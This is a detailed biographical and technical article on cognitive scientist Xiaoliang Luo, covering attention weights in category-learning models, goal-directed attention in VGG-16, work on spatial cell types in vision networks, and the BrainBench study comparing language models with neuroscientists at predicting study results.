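# Xiaoliang Luo: from neural-network models of the mind to language models that predict neuroscience results

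## Who Xiaoliang Luo is and the research tradition he trained in

Xiaoliang Luo, who also goes by Ken, is a computational cognitive scientist. He builds computer models of how people see, learn and form concepts, and compares them with human behaviour and brain data. His best-known work is BrainBench, a 2024 study in which large language models (LLMs) picked the true results of neuroscience experiments more often than neuroscientists did. An LLM is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Luo worked on vision before language models. His first papers added attention to deep convolutional neural networks (DCNNs), layered networks that recognise images with learned filters. He took this idea of attention from older psychology research on category learning, which is how people learn to sort things into kinds.

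*More about me*, the CV on Luo's website, lists a first degree in business management at the University of Sheffield from 2015 to 2017, a master's in information science at University College London (UCL) the following year, and a doctorate in computational neuroscience at UCL from 2018 to 2022, funded by a UK government studentship. Love (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists him as a graduate student for the same years and as a postdoctoral researcher from 2023. Neither CV gives the title of his thesis, but according to Technology Networks' *Xiaoliang “Ken” Luo, PhD*, it was about how higher brain regions interact with sensory areas while a person learns a concept. As a postdoctoral researcher at UCL, he worked on spatial cell types, which are neurons whose firing depends on where an animal is, and on uses of language models in neuroscience. He then held a fellowship at the Foresight Institute,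 a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), which Luo co-wrote, lists him as an independent researcher in London.

### Bradley Love's group at UCL

Bradley Love, who advised Luo's doctorate, taught psychology at the University of Texas at Austin from 1999 and became a professor at UCL in 2011. Love has since moved to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but co-authored nearly everything Luo published up to 2025. The UCL Love Lab studies how people learn and make decisions, using formal models, behavioural experiments and functional brain imaging together.

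A formal model here is a set of equations that takes a description of an object and returns the probability that a person will call it an A or a B. Researchers fit the model by adjusting a few numbers in the equations until its predicted choices are as close as possible to a participant's real ones, then check whether a rival model fits better. Love's group also uses the fitted model's internal quantities, such as how heavily the person weighs colour, to make predictions about that person's brain scans.

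*The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Roads and Love, 2020) cites two such results from the lab. Christiane Ahlheim and Love found that activity in the lateral occipital cortex, a visual area involved in object recognition, varies along more dimensions when the task requires attention to more features. Kurt Braunlich and Love estimated each participant's attention by fitting a model to that participant's choices, and found that the estimates correlated with differences in brain activity. These correlations suggest that the quantities in the models have some counterpart in the brain, but not that the brain computes with anything like the models' equations.

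Love's own model represents a concept as one or more clusters of similar experiences. When he discussed it on the Brain Inspired podcast in May 2020 (*BI 070 Bradley Love*), he was also using deep learning to explore how attention and sensory information interact with concept formation, which is close to the topic of Luo's doctorate.

Two postdoctoral researchers in the group appear repeatedly in Luo's papers. Brett Roads, who joined in 2018, works on psychological embeddings, which map objects so that the distance between two of them reflects how similar people judge them to be. In 2021 Roads and Love published one for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test computer-vision models. Robert Mok was at UCL with Love from 2017 to 2020 and, by Mok's own account, later worked at Cambridge and Royal Holloway before taking a post in Osaka. According to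 CiNet's *Robert Mok*, Mok's research centres on how the hippocampus, a brain region involved in fast learning and memory for episodes, helps to form concepts. In 2019 Mok and Love used clustering models of concept learning to give a non-spatial account of place cells and grid cells, the best-known types of spatial cell. Luo later addressed the same question in work on space. A third colleague, Nick Sexton, studied how the layers of deep networks correspond to brain regions, and in 2021 wrote a paper with Luo and Love on how language affects thought.

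### Attention weights in models of category learning

In a typical category-learning experiment, a participant sees an object, guesses its category, learns the right answer and goes on to the next object. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins ran the classic version in 1961. They used eight objects that varied in shape, colour and size, and divided them into two groups of four in six ways. In the Type I division, a single feature determines the group, so all the black objects might be in one group and all the white objects in the other. In Type II, the combination of two features determines the group. For example, black triangles and white circles form one group, white triangles and black circles form the other, and size is irrelevant. In Type IV, each group consists of one typical object and the three objects that differ from it in a single feature, so all three features matter.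 People found Type II easier than Type IV. This is hard to explain if people judge only by overall resemblance, because the members of a Type IV group resemble one another more.

Attention offers a way out. If people learn to ignore size in Type II, the problem shrinks to two features and becomes easy. Robert Nosofsky built this into a formal theory in 1986, the generalized context model. The distance between two objects x and y is

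d(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ |xₖ − yₖ|

where xₖ and yₖ are the objects' values on feature k, and wₖ is the attention weight, the number that sets how much that feature counts. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so that more attention to one feature means less for the rest. (*Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) has the same formula, for this model and for a rival that stores only the average member of each category.) Distance then becomes similarity:

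s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y))

The number c is the person's sensitivity. A high c means that similarity drops away quickly as objects move apart.

According to *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017), Shepard showed in 1987 that, across species, the chance of carrying over a response from one thing to another falls exponentially with the distance between them in an internal psychological space. Simple laboratory stimuli might have made this law look more accurate than it is, so *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) tested it with animals, fruits and vegetables. After a correction for noise, the exponential curve had an average correlation of 0.96 with people's responses, and in the generalisation data a more flexible curve did no better.

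Luo and his co-authors explain the weights with objects in a kitchen. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that each object has two features on a scale from 0 to 1, albedo (how much light its surface reflects) and size. A key scores (0.9, 0.1), a silver toaster (0.8, 0.8) and a salt shaker (0.3, 0.15). With equal weights of 0.5, the distance from key to toaster is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.40, and from key to salt shaker 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325. The key is nearer the salt shaker, the other small thing. Now let the person attend to shininess, with a weight of 0.9 on albedo and 0.1 on size. The objects have not changed, but the order has:

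| Pair | Distance, equal weights | Similarity (c = 5) | Distance, albedo 0.9 and size 0.1 | Similarity (c = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and toaster | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Key and salt shaker | 0.325 | 0.20 | 0.545 | 0.07 |

Geometrically, attention stretches the space along albedo and squeezes it along size.

Nosofsky's model turns similarity into a choice by adding up an object's similarity to every remembered member of a category and dividing by its total similarity to the remembered members of all categories. If the toaster is the only known member of category A and the salt shaker the only known member of category B, the model with equal weights puts the key in A with probability 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.20), or about 41 per cent. With attention on albedo, the probability is 87 per cent.

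The same arithmetic reproduces the 1961 puzzle. Here c is still 5, each object has a 0 or a 1 on each of the three features, and the model stores all eight objects. With equal weights, it is right 73 per cent of the time on Type II and 80 per cent on Type IV, which is the wrong way round. If the weight on size is split between shape and colour, accuracy on Type II rises to 86 per cent. Type IV gains nothing from this shift because all three of its features matter equally. This is again only an illustration, and the result depends on c. When sensitivity is low enough, Type IV stays ahead even with attention.

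Nosofsky put the idea to a stricter test with real data in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*. He had people identify 16 stimuli one by one and used their confusions to place the stimuli on a map. He then used the map to predict how people would sort the same stimuli in four different categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate only if he assumed that attention changes the similarities between stimuli from task to task. The result is more convincing because the map came from a separate task, which left much less room to tune the model to the sorting data. But the modeller still chose the attention weights afterwards to fit each task.

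John Kruschke's ALCOVE, published in 1992, closes part of that gap by putting Nosofsky's remembered examples and distance formula in a small neural network that adjusts its own attention weights after every error. The modeller sets only how fast the weights change, and the model predicts their final values. SUSTAIN, which Love published with Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis in 2004, also learns its attention weights, but it groups examples into clusters instead of storing every one. It starts with a single cluster and adds another only when the existing ones lead to a surprising failure, so a simple category may need one cluster and a category with odd exceptions may need several. Luo, Roads and Love name these three models as the source of their own attention mechanism.

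All three use one set of weights for all categories. *Why shared attention vectors fail* (2026) argues instead for a separate set for each outcome a learner might predict. Luo's 2020 study also uses separate weights, one set for each search target, but for a different reason. Someone looking for keys knows the goal before seeing the scene, whereas a learner in a sorting task does not yet know which answer is right.

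### The limit of hand-coded features

The equations can't extract albedo from a photograph, so someone had to decide that albedo and size were the features that mattered in the kitchen, and then measure them. This was normal in the field. The models that Wills reviews in *Models of Categorization* mostly concern adults sorting abstract visual forms, where prior knowledge is unlikely to help much. Such stimuli make for clean experiments, but they leave open whether attention weights would help with the things people look at outside the laboratory, which vary in far more than two or three ways.

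Nosofsky's method of deriving the map from people's confusions or similarity judgements avoids the need to guess the features, but it scales badly. Eight objects make 28 pairs to compare, and 120 objects make 7,140. In one experiment by Nosofsky and colleagues, participants learned to sort 120 igneous rocks into ten categories. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) reanalyses those data, taking the map's coordinates from vision-language models, which are networks that learn from pictures and text together. It still uses the 1986 choice rule, with a small allowance for random guessing, to predict how often people put each rock in each category.

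Luo had turned to neural networks for the same purpose five years earlier. An LLM learns its own features from text, and a DCNN learns them from the pixels of an image, so nobody has to specify a feature such as albedo by hand. The early filters of a DCNN detect simple patterns such as edges, later ones combine these into textures and parts of objects, and the last layers classify the image. But most DCNNs had no place for a goal either, and would process a photograph of a kitchen in the same way whether the user was looking for the keys or the toaster.

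## Neural-network models of attention, concept learning and space, 2020 to 2025

In 2020 Luo, Roads and Love added goal-directed attention to VGG-16, a widely used DCNN with about 138 million parameters that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They kept all of those parameters fixed and let only a small set of attention weights change with the goal, reasoning that a person's visual system stays much the same when the person switches from looking for keys to looking for a cat.

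### Attention as 512 extra numbers

VGG-16 passes an image through five blocks of filters, then through layers that classify it. The fourth block ends in 512 filters, each producing a coarse map of where its pattern occurs in the image. Luo and colleagues inserted a layer after this block that multiplies each map by one number, the attention weight for that filter. A weight of 0 turns the filter off, a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a larger weight amplifies it. Weights cannot be negative, in keeping with what neuroscientists know about how attention modulates neurons. Because each weight applies to a whole map, the layer can emphasise a kind of feature but not a region of the image.

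To find the weights for a target, say Chihuahuas, the researchers trained the network on ImageNet's photographs again but let only the 512 weights change. The goal enters through the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

loss = α · CE, if the image shows the target

loss = (1 − α)/(N − 1) · CE, if it shows anything else

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right category. N is the number of categories, here 1,000, and α is the intensity of attention. The study used five intensities:

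| α | Weight of a target image | Weight of any other image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (no selective attention) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.002 (weak) | 0.002 | about 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.5 (balanced) | 0.5 | about 0.0005 | 999 |
| 0.999 (strong) | 0.999 | about 0.000001 | about 1 million |
| 1 (complete focus) | 1 | 0 | no limit |

At α = 0.5 the target category has as much weight as the other 999 combined, and at α = 1 training does not penalize the network for classifying every image as the target.

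These attention weights depend only on the target and are the same for every picture, unlike those in transformers, the networks behind LLMs, which depend on the input. Grace Lindsay and Kenneth Miller had already built goal-directed attention into a DCNN in 2018, but they turned each network into a yes-or-no detector for one category. Luo and colleagues kept all 1,000 categories as possible answers, which is a harder constraint and, they argue, closer to how the brain reuses one visual system for many tasks.

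Their opening demonstration uses a photograph from 1965 in which many people can't see any object until someone mentions a Dalmatian. VGG-16's top prediction was "shower curtain", with a probability of 5 per cent, but adding the weights for Dalmatians changed it to "dalmatian", at 55 per cent. A network that labelled every photograph "dalmatian" would also pass this test, so the main experiments counted false alarms as well.

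### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The researchers trained weights for 200 target categories at each of the five intensities, which made 1,000 models. They tested every model on standard ImageNet photographs, blends of two photographs at half strength each, and natural adversarial images. Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that DCNNs tend to get badly wrong, often because the networks rely on colour, texture or background. In one example, a network confidently labelled a dragonfly a banana.

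A hit meant that the target was in the picture and among the network's five most probable categories. A false alarm meant that the target was among those five but not in the picture. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a network has 80 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms, so that d′ is 1.68. If attention raises these rates to 95 and 40 per cent, d′ rises to 1.90, because z increases more for the hit rate than for the false-alarm rate. If more attention raises them to 98 and 70 per cent, d′ drops to 1.53. A second measure, the criterion, falls as the network becomes more likely to report the target, whatever the picture shows.

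In all three tests, hits and false alarms both rose with α and the criterion fell. Sensitivity was highest at α = 0.5 for the standard and blended images, and at 0.999 for the natural adversarial ones. Luo and colleagues had predicted a peak at or near the balanced value, and they treat all three results as confirmation. The third fits only loosely, since they label 0.999 as strong. The exact location of the other two peaks is also uncertain, because the study tested no values between 0.002 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.999. The trade-off between hits and false alarms is much better supported, because it appeared on every kind of image.

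As expected, higher intensities also spread the weights further apart and set more of them to exactly zero. One interpretation in the paper is that many filters in a general-purpose network only add noise to a particular search, and that attention helps by switching them off.

### Comparison with retraining the last layer

Engineers often adapt a vision network to a new task by retraining only its last layer. Luo and colleagues did this with VGG-16, using the same loss and images as for the attention layer, and the attention layer achieved a higher d′ on all three tests. The last layer has 4,096,000 weights, 8,000 times as many as the attention layer, so retraining it for 200 targets would require storing about 819 million weights instead of about 102,000.

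They hadn't expected this result. They attribute it to the last layer coming too late to change how the network represents the picture, whereas a change in the middle affects everything after it. They didn't test that explanation directly, and they made the comparison only at α = 0.5 and with VGG-16. The retrained layer could also have done worse because it had many more weights to fit to the same data.

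*A neuroscience-inspired approach to transfer learning*, a post on Love's website, adds that the attention layer may be easier to interpret because each weight belongs to one whole feature map. This is true of the layer, but the 2020 paper is more cautious about interpreting the filters. The weights in the kitchen example applied to albedo and size, but nobody knows whether a filter in the middle of VGG-16 corresponds to any feature a person would recognise.

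Luo also co-wrote several papers that colleagues led. Freddie Bickford Smith led *The perceptual boost of visual attention is task-dependent in naturalistic settings* (2020) and *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design* (2021). Both compared networks with and without attention to find out which visual tasks benefit most from it. Nikolay Dagaev led *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2022), and Love's publication list gives Luo as the third of its six authors. Shortcuts are superficial cues, such as a background that happens to go with a category. Dagaev's method uses a small network to find the images that such cues make easy, then gives those images less weight when training a larger network. Luo was also the third of eight authors on *Adaptive stretching of representations across brain regions and deep learning model layers* (2025), led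 by Xin-Ya Zhang. It found that neural activity in monkeys stretches along whichever feature, colour or motion, matters for the current decision. A deep network trained on the same task showed similar stretching without a dedicated attention mechanism, so stretching alone is weak evidence for such a mechanism.

### A model that learns concepts from pictures

In the 2020 study, the experimenter chose the target and trained the attention weights for it in advance, on photographs from ImageNet's training set of about 1.3 million. A person in a category-learning experiment has to work out what matters from a handful of examples. In *Coordinating multiple mental faculties during learning*, Luo, Mok and colleagues (2025) built a model in which the attention weights come from the learning process itself. The paper is almost certainly the published form of the 2023 preprint *A controller-peripheral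 architecture and costly energy principle for learning*, which has the same four authors and almost the same abstract.

The model has two parts, a controller and a peripheral. The controller represents the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area at the front of the brain. It is an extended version of SUSTAIN, the clustering model that Love helped to develop. The peripheral represents the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that recognises objects. It is VGG-16 up to its fourth block, with the 512 attention weights from 2020.

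The pictures show eight insects that differ in their legs (thick or thin), antennae (thick or thin) and mouth (pincer or shovel). Before any category learning, the researchers trained a new output layer to report these three features, using 1,024 rotated, flipped or skewed copies of each picture. They compare this training to the instructions human participants receive, but concede that people need far fewer examples. So the experimenters still picked the features, as in the older models, although the network has to extract them from pixels.

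On each trial, the peripheral turns a picture into three numbers between 0 and 1. The controller compares these with its clusters using attention-weighted distance and exponential similarity, much as the older models do. Each cluster has one association weight for category A and one for category B, and the most similar clusters influence the answer most.

Feedback then changes the controller in two ways. First, the model checks how strongly the clusters supported the correct answer. A cluster's support is

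(w_correct − w_incorrect) / (|w_correct| + |w_incorrect|)

If a cluster has a weight of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, its support is 0.5 when A is correct and −0.5 when B is correct. If the average support across all clusters, weighted by their activity, falls below a threshold, the controller adds a new cluster at the current insect's position. The controller also adjusts its association weights, cluster positions and attention weights to reduce the error.

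The peripheral changes last, and the categorisation error plays no part in its update. It reduces a different quantity:

L = λ · (mean squared change in the clusters' outputs) + (sum of the 512 attention weights)

The first term penalises any disturbance to the controller's clusters. The second, the paper's "costly energy principle", penalises every active filter, and λ sets the balance between them. If only the legs determine the category, the controller learns to ignore the mouth, so the peripheral can switch off filters that serve only the mouth without disturbing the clusters. If the mouth matters, switching off those filters would change the clusters' outputs and raise the first term.

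### Tests against behaviour and brain scans

Luo and colleagues ran the model 500 times on the six problems from 1961, with a different order of insects each time. It reproduced the human order of difficulty, with Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III to V, and finally Type VI, which requires the learner to memorise all eight objects. For Types I to VI, the most common numbers of clusters were 2, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 8, the same as SUSTAIN's. The researchers had tuned the model's settings to human learning curves, so the match shows that the model can produce the pattern but doesn't count as a prediction. A smaller result is better evidence for the model. The network had the most trouble reading the mouth from the pictures, and people also made more errors and took longer when the mouth was relevant.

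The brain data came from an earlier experiment by Michael Mack, Love and Alison Preston, in which participants learned Types I, II and VI in a scanner. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's choices and compared its internal quantities with data from two brain areas.

For the vmPFC, they used a compression score, which measures how unevenly attention is spread over the three features. It is 1 when all attention is on one feature, about 0.37 when two features share it equally and 0 when all three do. Mack, Preston and Love had reported that activity in the vmPFC becomes more compressed during learning, and more so for problems with fewer relevant features. The controller's attention weights showed the same pattern. SUSTAIN's attention weights had already shown it in the earlier study, so this result mainly confirms that the extended version still reproduces the pattern.

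The comparison with the lateral occipital cortex tests the new part of the model. If this area supplies only what the task requires, its activity should distinguish the insects best when all three features matter. The researchers trained classifiers to tell pairs of insects apart from the scans, and the error rate fell from Type I to Type II to Type VI. The model's peripheral lost less information about the features and silenced fewer filters in the same order. The effect in the brain was small, with classifier error falling by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional relevant feature. Every participant learned Type VI first, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the difference. The researchers did not run a new test on the third region, the hippocampus. They assumed that the controller's clusters describe it well because those clusters match SUSTAIN's, which earlier studies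 had linked to hippocampal activity.

To test whether the division into controller and peripheral is necessary, Luo and colleagues trained a version the way engineers usually train networks, adjusting every part to reduce the categorisation error. This version was unstable from trial to trial, added more clusters than it needed and failed to reproduce the human learning curves. The failure counts against that particular alternative, though there may be other ways to stabilise it. The paper describes the controller-peripheral architecture as a framework for building theories, not as a theory.

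### Place-like units in networks that never navigate

Luo's work with Mok and Love on space uses vision networks for a different purpose, to check claims about the brain. Neuroscientists have named several kinds of cell in and around the hippocampus after what seems to make them fire. Place cells respond to a location, head-direction cells to the direction an animal faces, and border cells to a nearby wall. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) argue that such cells would turn up in any sufficiently complex network. They also argue that the cells need not be especially important for knowing where one is, contrary to the common inference that animals use them to find their way.

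They built a virtual laboratory room with a square area in which a simulated animal could stand at 289 locations and look in 24 directions, giving 6,936 views. They fed the views into three image-recognition networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer), none of which had been trained in navigation. They also tested untrained copies with random weights.

Linear regression on the networks' activity could recover the animal's position, heading and distance to the nearest wall. Even when fitted to only 30 per cent of locations, it predicted these for the other locations with much less error than guessing or always choosing the centre. Untrained networks also beat these baselines, though VGG-16 was more accurate when trained.

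The researchers then applied criteria from neuroscience to individual units in the networks. For example, a unit counted as place-like if it was active over a patch of floor of suitable size, and as border-like if it was sufficiently more active near one wall than in the centre. Many units in every layer met at least one criterion, and most responded to a mixture of place, direction and borders.

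Finally, they removed the units that best matched a cell type and refitted the regression to the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, even when they removed a large share of these units, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units the regression relied on most reduced accuracy more, but some spatial information survived. So in these networks, information about space is spread widely and is not concentrated in the units that look spatial. However, they refitted the regression after each removal, and an animal that suddenly lost its place cells might not be able to adapt in the same way.

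### The reviewers' objections

eLife, which published the study as a reviewed preprint in August 2024, rated the findings "important" but the evidence for the conclusion "incomplete". The three reviewers of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* mostly accepted that the networks contain spatial information. They disagreed with the step from there to the brain.

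One reviewer objected that the room's walls have distinctive patterns, so filters that detect edges may be enough to identify a location, and a plainer room might give a different result. The same reviewer pointed out that spatial cells in rodents keep firing in darkness, where a network that depends on images would have no useful input. Another reviewer asked about grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations and are missing from the analysis. That reviewer also suggested that fitting the regression to spatial targets turns an object-recognition network into a navigation system. This last objection is weaker, because the networks' own weights never changed and the search for place-like units did not use the regression.

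The third reviewer had the most detailed criticism. Units that responded to place regardless of direction were a small minority, unlike in the hippocampus, and the published examples were more weakly tuned than real place cells. The border-like units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle, whereas many real border cells don't depend on direction. The paper also did not discuss the evidence for place cells from experiments that manipulate them and observe the animal's behavior. The reviewer considered the networks a useful null hypothesis, but said the authors had not tested whether real cells exceed that baseline.

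In their reply, Luo, Mok and Love agreed with part of this. They described the paper as a cautionary tale and said that they had never meant the networks as a model of the brain. In the paper itself, they had made the stronger claim that intuitive notions of cell type "should be relegated to history". The evidence supports the more modest position in their reply, since it shows that a unit can meet the usual criteria for a place cell without belonging to a navigation system. Removing units from a vision network can't settle whether place cells are superfluous in the brain.

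Luo and colleagues planned to blur the images to approximate rodent vision, try other rooms, and test how the units respond when the surroundings change. In December 2025, eLife still listed their paper as not revised.

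## BrainBench: testing language models against neuroscientists, 2023 to 2024

BrainBench, which Luo created with Love and 37 co-authors, uses text instead of images. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) begins with the problem that thousands of earlier papers may bear on a new experiment, many of them noisy or hard to reconcile, and nobody can read them all. An LLM's training covers far more of them than a person could read. LLMs also tend to blend what they have learned into plausible falsehoods. This is a fault when a user wants a correct citation, but Luo and colleagues argue that the same blending could help with prediction. Most science benchmarks at the time tested recall of accepted facts, so they couldn't show whether it did.

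Love's group at UCL ran the project with funding from the UK's Economic and Social Research Council, Microsoft and the Royal Society. The supplement to *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* lists the contributors to each task, starting with those who did the most. Only Luo and Love are listed for concept and strategy and for primary writing, and Luo comes first for model evaluation and data analysis. Akilles Rechardt comes first for building the online experiment, Guangzhi Sun for the extra training that produced BrainGPT, Kevin Nejad for the test items that GPT-4 wrote, and Felipe Yáñez for the work on human-machine teams. Bati Yilmaz comes first among both the 33 people who wrote test items and the 30 who checked them. Luo helped check the items but wrote none of them.

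### How an item works

Each BrainBench item starts with a 2023 abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. The item writer changes the result but leaves the background and methods alone. The edit might swap the roles of two brain regions, or change "decreases" to "increases" wherever the finding is mentioned. One item needed six such changes. The altered abstract has to be false but coherent, so that spotting the error requires knowledge of neuroscience. The test-taker then tries to pick the original from the two versions.

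Experts wrote 200 items: 75 on behaviour and cognition, 51 on systems and circuits, and 74 on disease, cells and molecules, and development. GPT-4 wrote another 100 items following a long list of rules, and eight of its items matched the human version word for word. The main scores come from the 200 expert items, and the GPT-4 items gave similar results.

The models didn't answer in words. Luo and colleagues fed each version to a model separately and measured its perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to the model:

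PPL(X) = exp(−(1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens))

Here X is the abstract, t is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. For a text of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the average negative logarithm is 0.92, and the perplexity is exp(0.92), or about 2.5. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among two or three equally likely tokens.

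The model's choice is the version with the lower perplexity, and its confidence is the gap between the two perplexities. In an example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024), the original has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered version has 2.173, so the model correctly chooses the original with a confidence of 0.714. Gaps on real items can be much smaller. The supplement plots three items token by token, and in two of them the gap stays well under 0.2.

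The two versions are identical up to the first edit, so their tokens have the same probabilities until that point. The whole difference comes from the edited words and whatever follows them. But the probability of those words depends on everything before them, so a description of the methods can still affect the choice.

### The scores

Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and a newsletter. They excluded 31 for reasons such as failing simple attention checks or admitting to cheating. The remaining 171 averaged ten years of research experience, and most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff. Each participant judged nine items, six written by experts and three by GPT-4, and rated their own confidence and expertise on each.

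The experts were right 63.4 per cent of the time and the 15 models averaged 81.4 per cent, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Every model beat the experts' average overall and in each of the five subfields. Counting only the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise raised the human score to 66.2 per cent. According to the preprint by Luo and colleagues, which has the same main figures, this top fifth starts at a rating of around 50 out of 100, so many of these answers probably came from people who did not consider themselves specialists in the topic.

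The models came from four families, Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral, released between November 2022 and September 2023. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 180 billion. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, beat their chat versions by roughly 3 points. Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model for conversation makes it worse at scientific inference. But the training might only distort the token probabilities that the test relies on, without any loss of knowledge.

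The models and the experts also differed in which items were hard for them. The researchers measured an item's difficulty by the share of correct answers for people and by the perplexity gap for models. The rank correlation averaged 0.75 between pairs of models, but only 0.15 between a model and the experts. Some of this difference is probably noise, because the experts gave 1,011 answers to the 200 items, or about five per item. A share based on five answers is a rough measure of difficulty, which weakens its correlation with other measures.

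Luo and colleagues sorted each model's items by confidence into 20 bins of ten and calculated the accuracy in each bin. Accuracy rose with confidence in all 15 models, as it did in the experts. This is a fairly weak form of calibration, because a perplexity gap is not a probability and can't show whether a model that is 80 per cent sure is right 80 per cent of the time. In the preprint, they described the result more boldly than in the journal version, writing that the models "knew when their predictions were likely to be right or wrong". The group later based its work on human-machine teams on this calibration and on the low overlap between the items that were difficult for the models and those that were difficult for the experts.

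### What the checks rule out

A model could do well on BrainBench without using the methods if the false sentences looked odd on their own. To check this, Luo and colleagues tested the models on the altered sentences without the rest of the abstract, and accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy fell less when they mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so general neuroscience context helps but doesn't account for the full score.

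The models might also have memorised the abstracts during training. The standard test for this compares perplexity with zlib, a compression program that has no access to the model's training data:

ratio = ZLIB(X) / PPL(X)

A text has a high ratio if zlib can't compress it well but the model predicts it well, which suggests that the model has memorised it. Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which probably appears many times in the training data, showed this pattern. The BrainBench abstracts didn't, but neither did scientific articles that were definitely in Galactica's training data. The ratios for those articles largely overlapped with the ratios for articles that were definitely not in it. Luo and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign that LLMs store articles as general patterns. The overlap also means that the check can detect a passage that appears many times in the training data, but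 not an abstract that appears once.

The dates are better evidence, because the training data of Llama 2, Galactica and Falcon end in 2022, before the journal published any of the abstracts. Mistral's cutoff is unknown. The models could still have seen preprints, which often circulate months before the journal version. If preprints had helped, items from early 2023 should have been easier than later ones. The correlation between publication date and difficulty was between −0.03 and 0.03 for the three largest models, so a big preprint effect is unlikely. The group also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, without preprints or BrainBench items. It too reached the experts' level, according to *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024).

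### BrainGPT

BrainGPT is Mistral-7B with further training on neuroscience. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices and x is its input, the output changes from Wx to

h = Wx + BAx

Training changes only A and B, two thin matrices whose shared dimension is called the rank. If a matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, retraining it would mean adjusting 16.8 million numbers. At rank 256, which the team used, A and B have 2.1 million between them. LoRA still added 629 million weights to Mistral, about 8 per cent of the total. Luo had used a similar approach in 2020, when he froze VGG-16 and trained only 512 attention weights.

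The training text consisted of about 333,000 abstracts and 123,000 full articles from 100 journals, covering 2002 to 2022, for a total of 1.3 billion tokens. One pass through it took about 65 hours on a single graphics processor, and the team made two passes.

BrainGPT scored 86 per cent on BrainBench, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, 3 points higher than plain Mistral. On 200 items, that is only about six more correct answers. Luo and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their test compared the perplexity of the correct abstracts before and after the extra training. It shows that the model had become better at predicting neuroscience text, which could happen without it getting any better at separating true results from false ones.

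### Objections and replies

The human sample is large enough to estimate the experts' average to within about 3 points, and the items were spread evenly among participants. But each participant judged only nine abstracts, too few to measure how well a specialist would do within their own specialism. Participants also weren't allowed to look anything up. Neither were the models, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but a scientist planning an experiment would check the literature first.

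Another worry is that the edits leave traces, such as a clumsy phrase where someone has reversed a finding. Luo and colleagues can answer that accuracy fell when the models had only the altered sentences. A finer analysis in the supplement follows Mistral-7B through each abstract. At the first changed word, the original was already the less surprising version in 71 per cent of items. By the end of the abstract this had risen to 83 per cent, because 20 per cent of items had moved from wrong to right and 8 per cent from right to wrong. Most of the correct choices were therefore in place before any later edits, though an odd word at the first edit could still have decided some of them.

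Leaks from the rest of the abstract are harder to rule out. Scientists write abstracts after they know the result, and the opening sentences may already lean towards it. The context check can't isolate these hints, because removing the context also removes the methods. As a safeguard, the instructions required item writers to change anything that gave the original away, such as a later reference to "this decrease", and both experts and GPT-4 checked the items. This should catch open contradictions but not a slant in how scientists introduce their question. The neuroscientists who took the test read the same sentences, so leaks alone don't explain why the models did better. Leaks could still make both groups' scores higher than if they had predicted the results before the experiment.

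Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, recommend the stricter standard of forecasting before the experiment, so that neither the model nor the person who writes the prompt can know the answer. Their own study partly met this standard by using unpublished results from an experiment on how people react to men and women who show anger at work. GPT-4's average forecasts of 24 effect sizes correlated at 0.89 with the real ones, compared with 0.87 for 119 researchers and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. But most of the correlation came from differences between the six qualities that participants rated, such as warmth and dominance, and the effects of gender were unexpectedly small.

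The perplexity rule also favours the result that best fits the existing literature. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses the perplexity of abstracts to measure how surprising a paper is, and checks the measure against 33 papers from reports on the year's breakthroughs. If that measure works, BrainBench's rule should do worst on the most important discoveries. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, warning that scientists might drop a study because a model predicts a different outcome, when the study could have exposed a gap or error in the literature.

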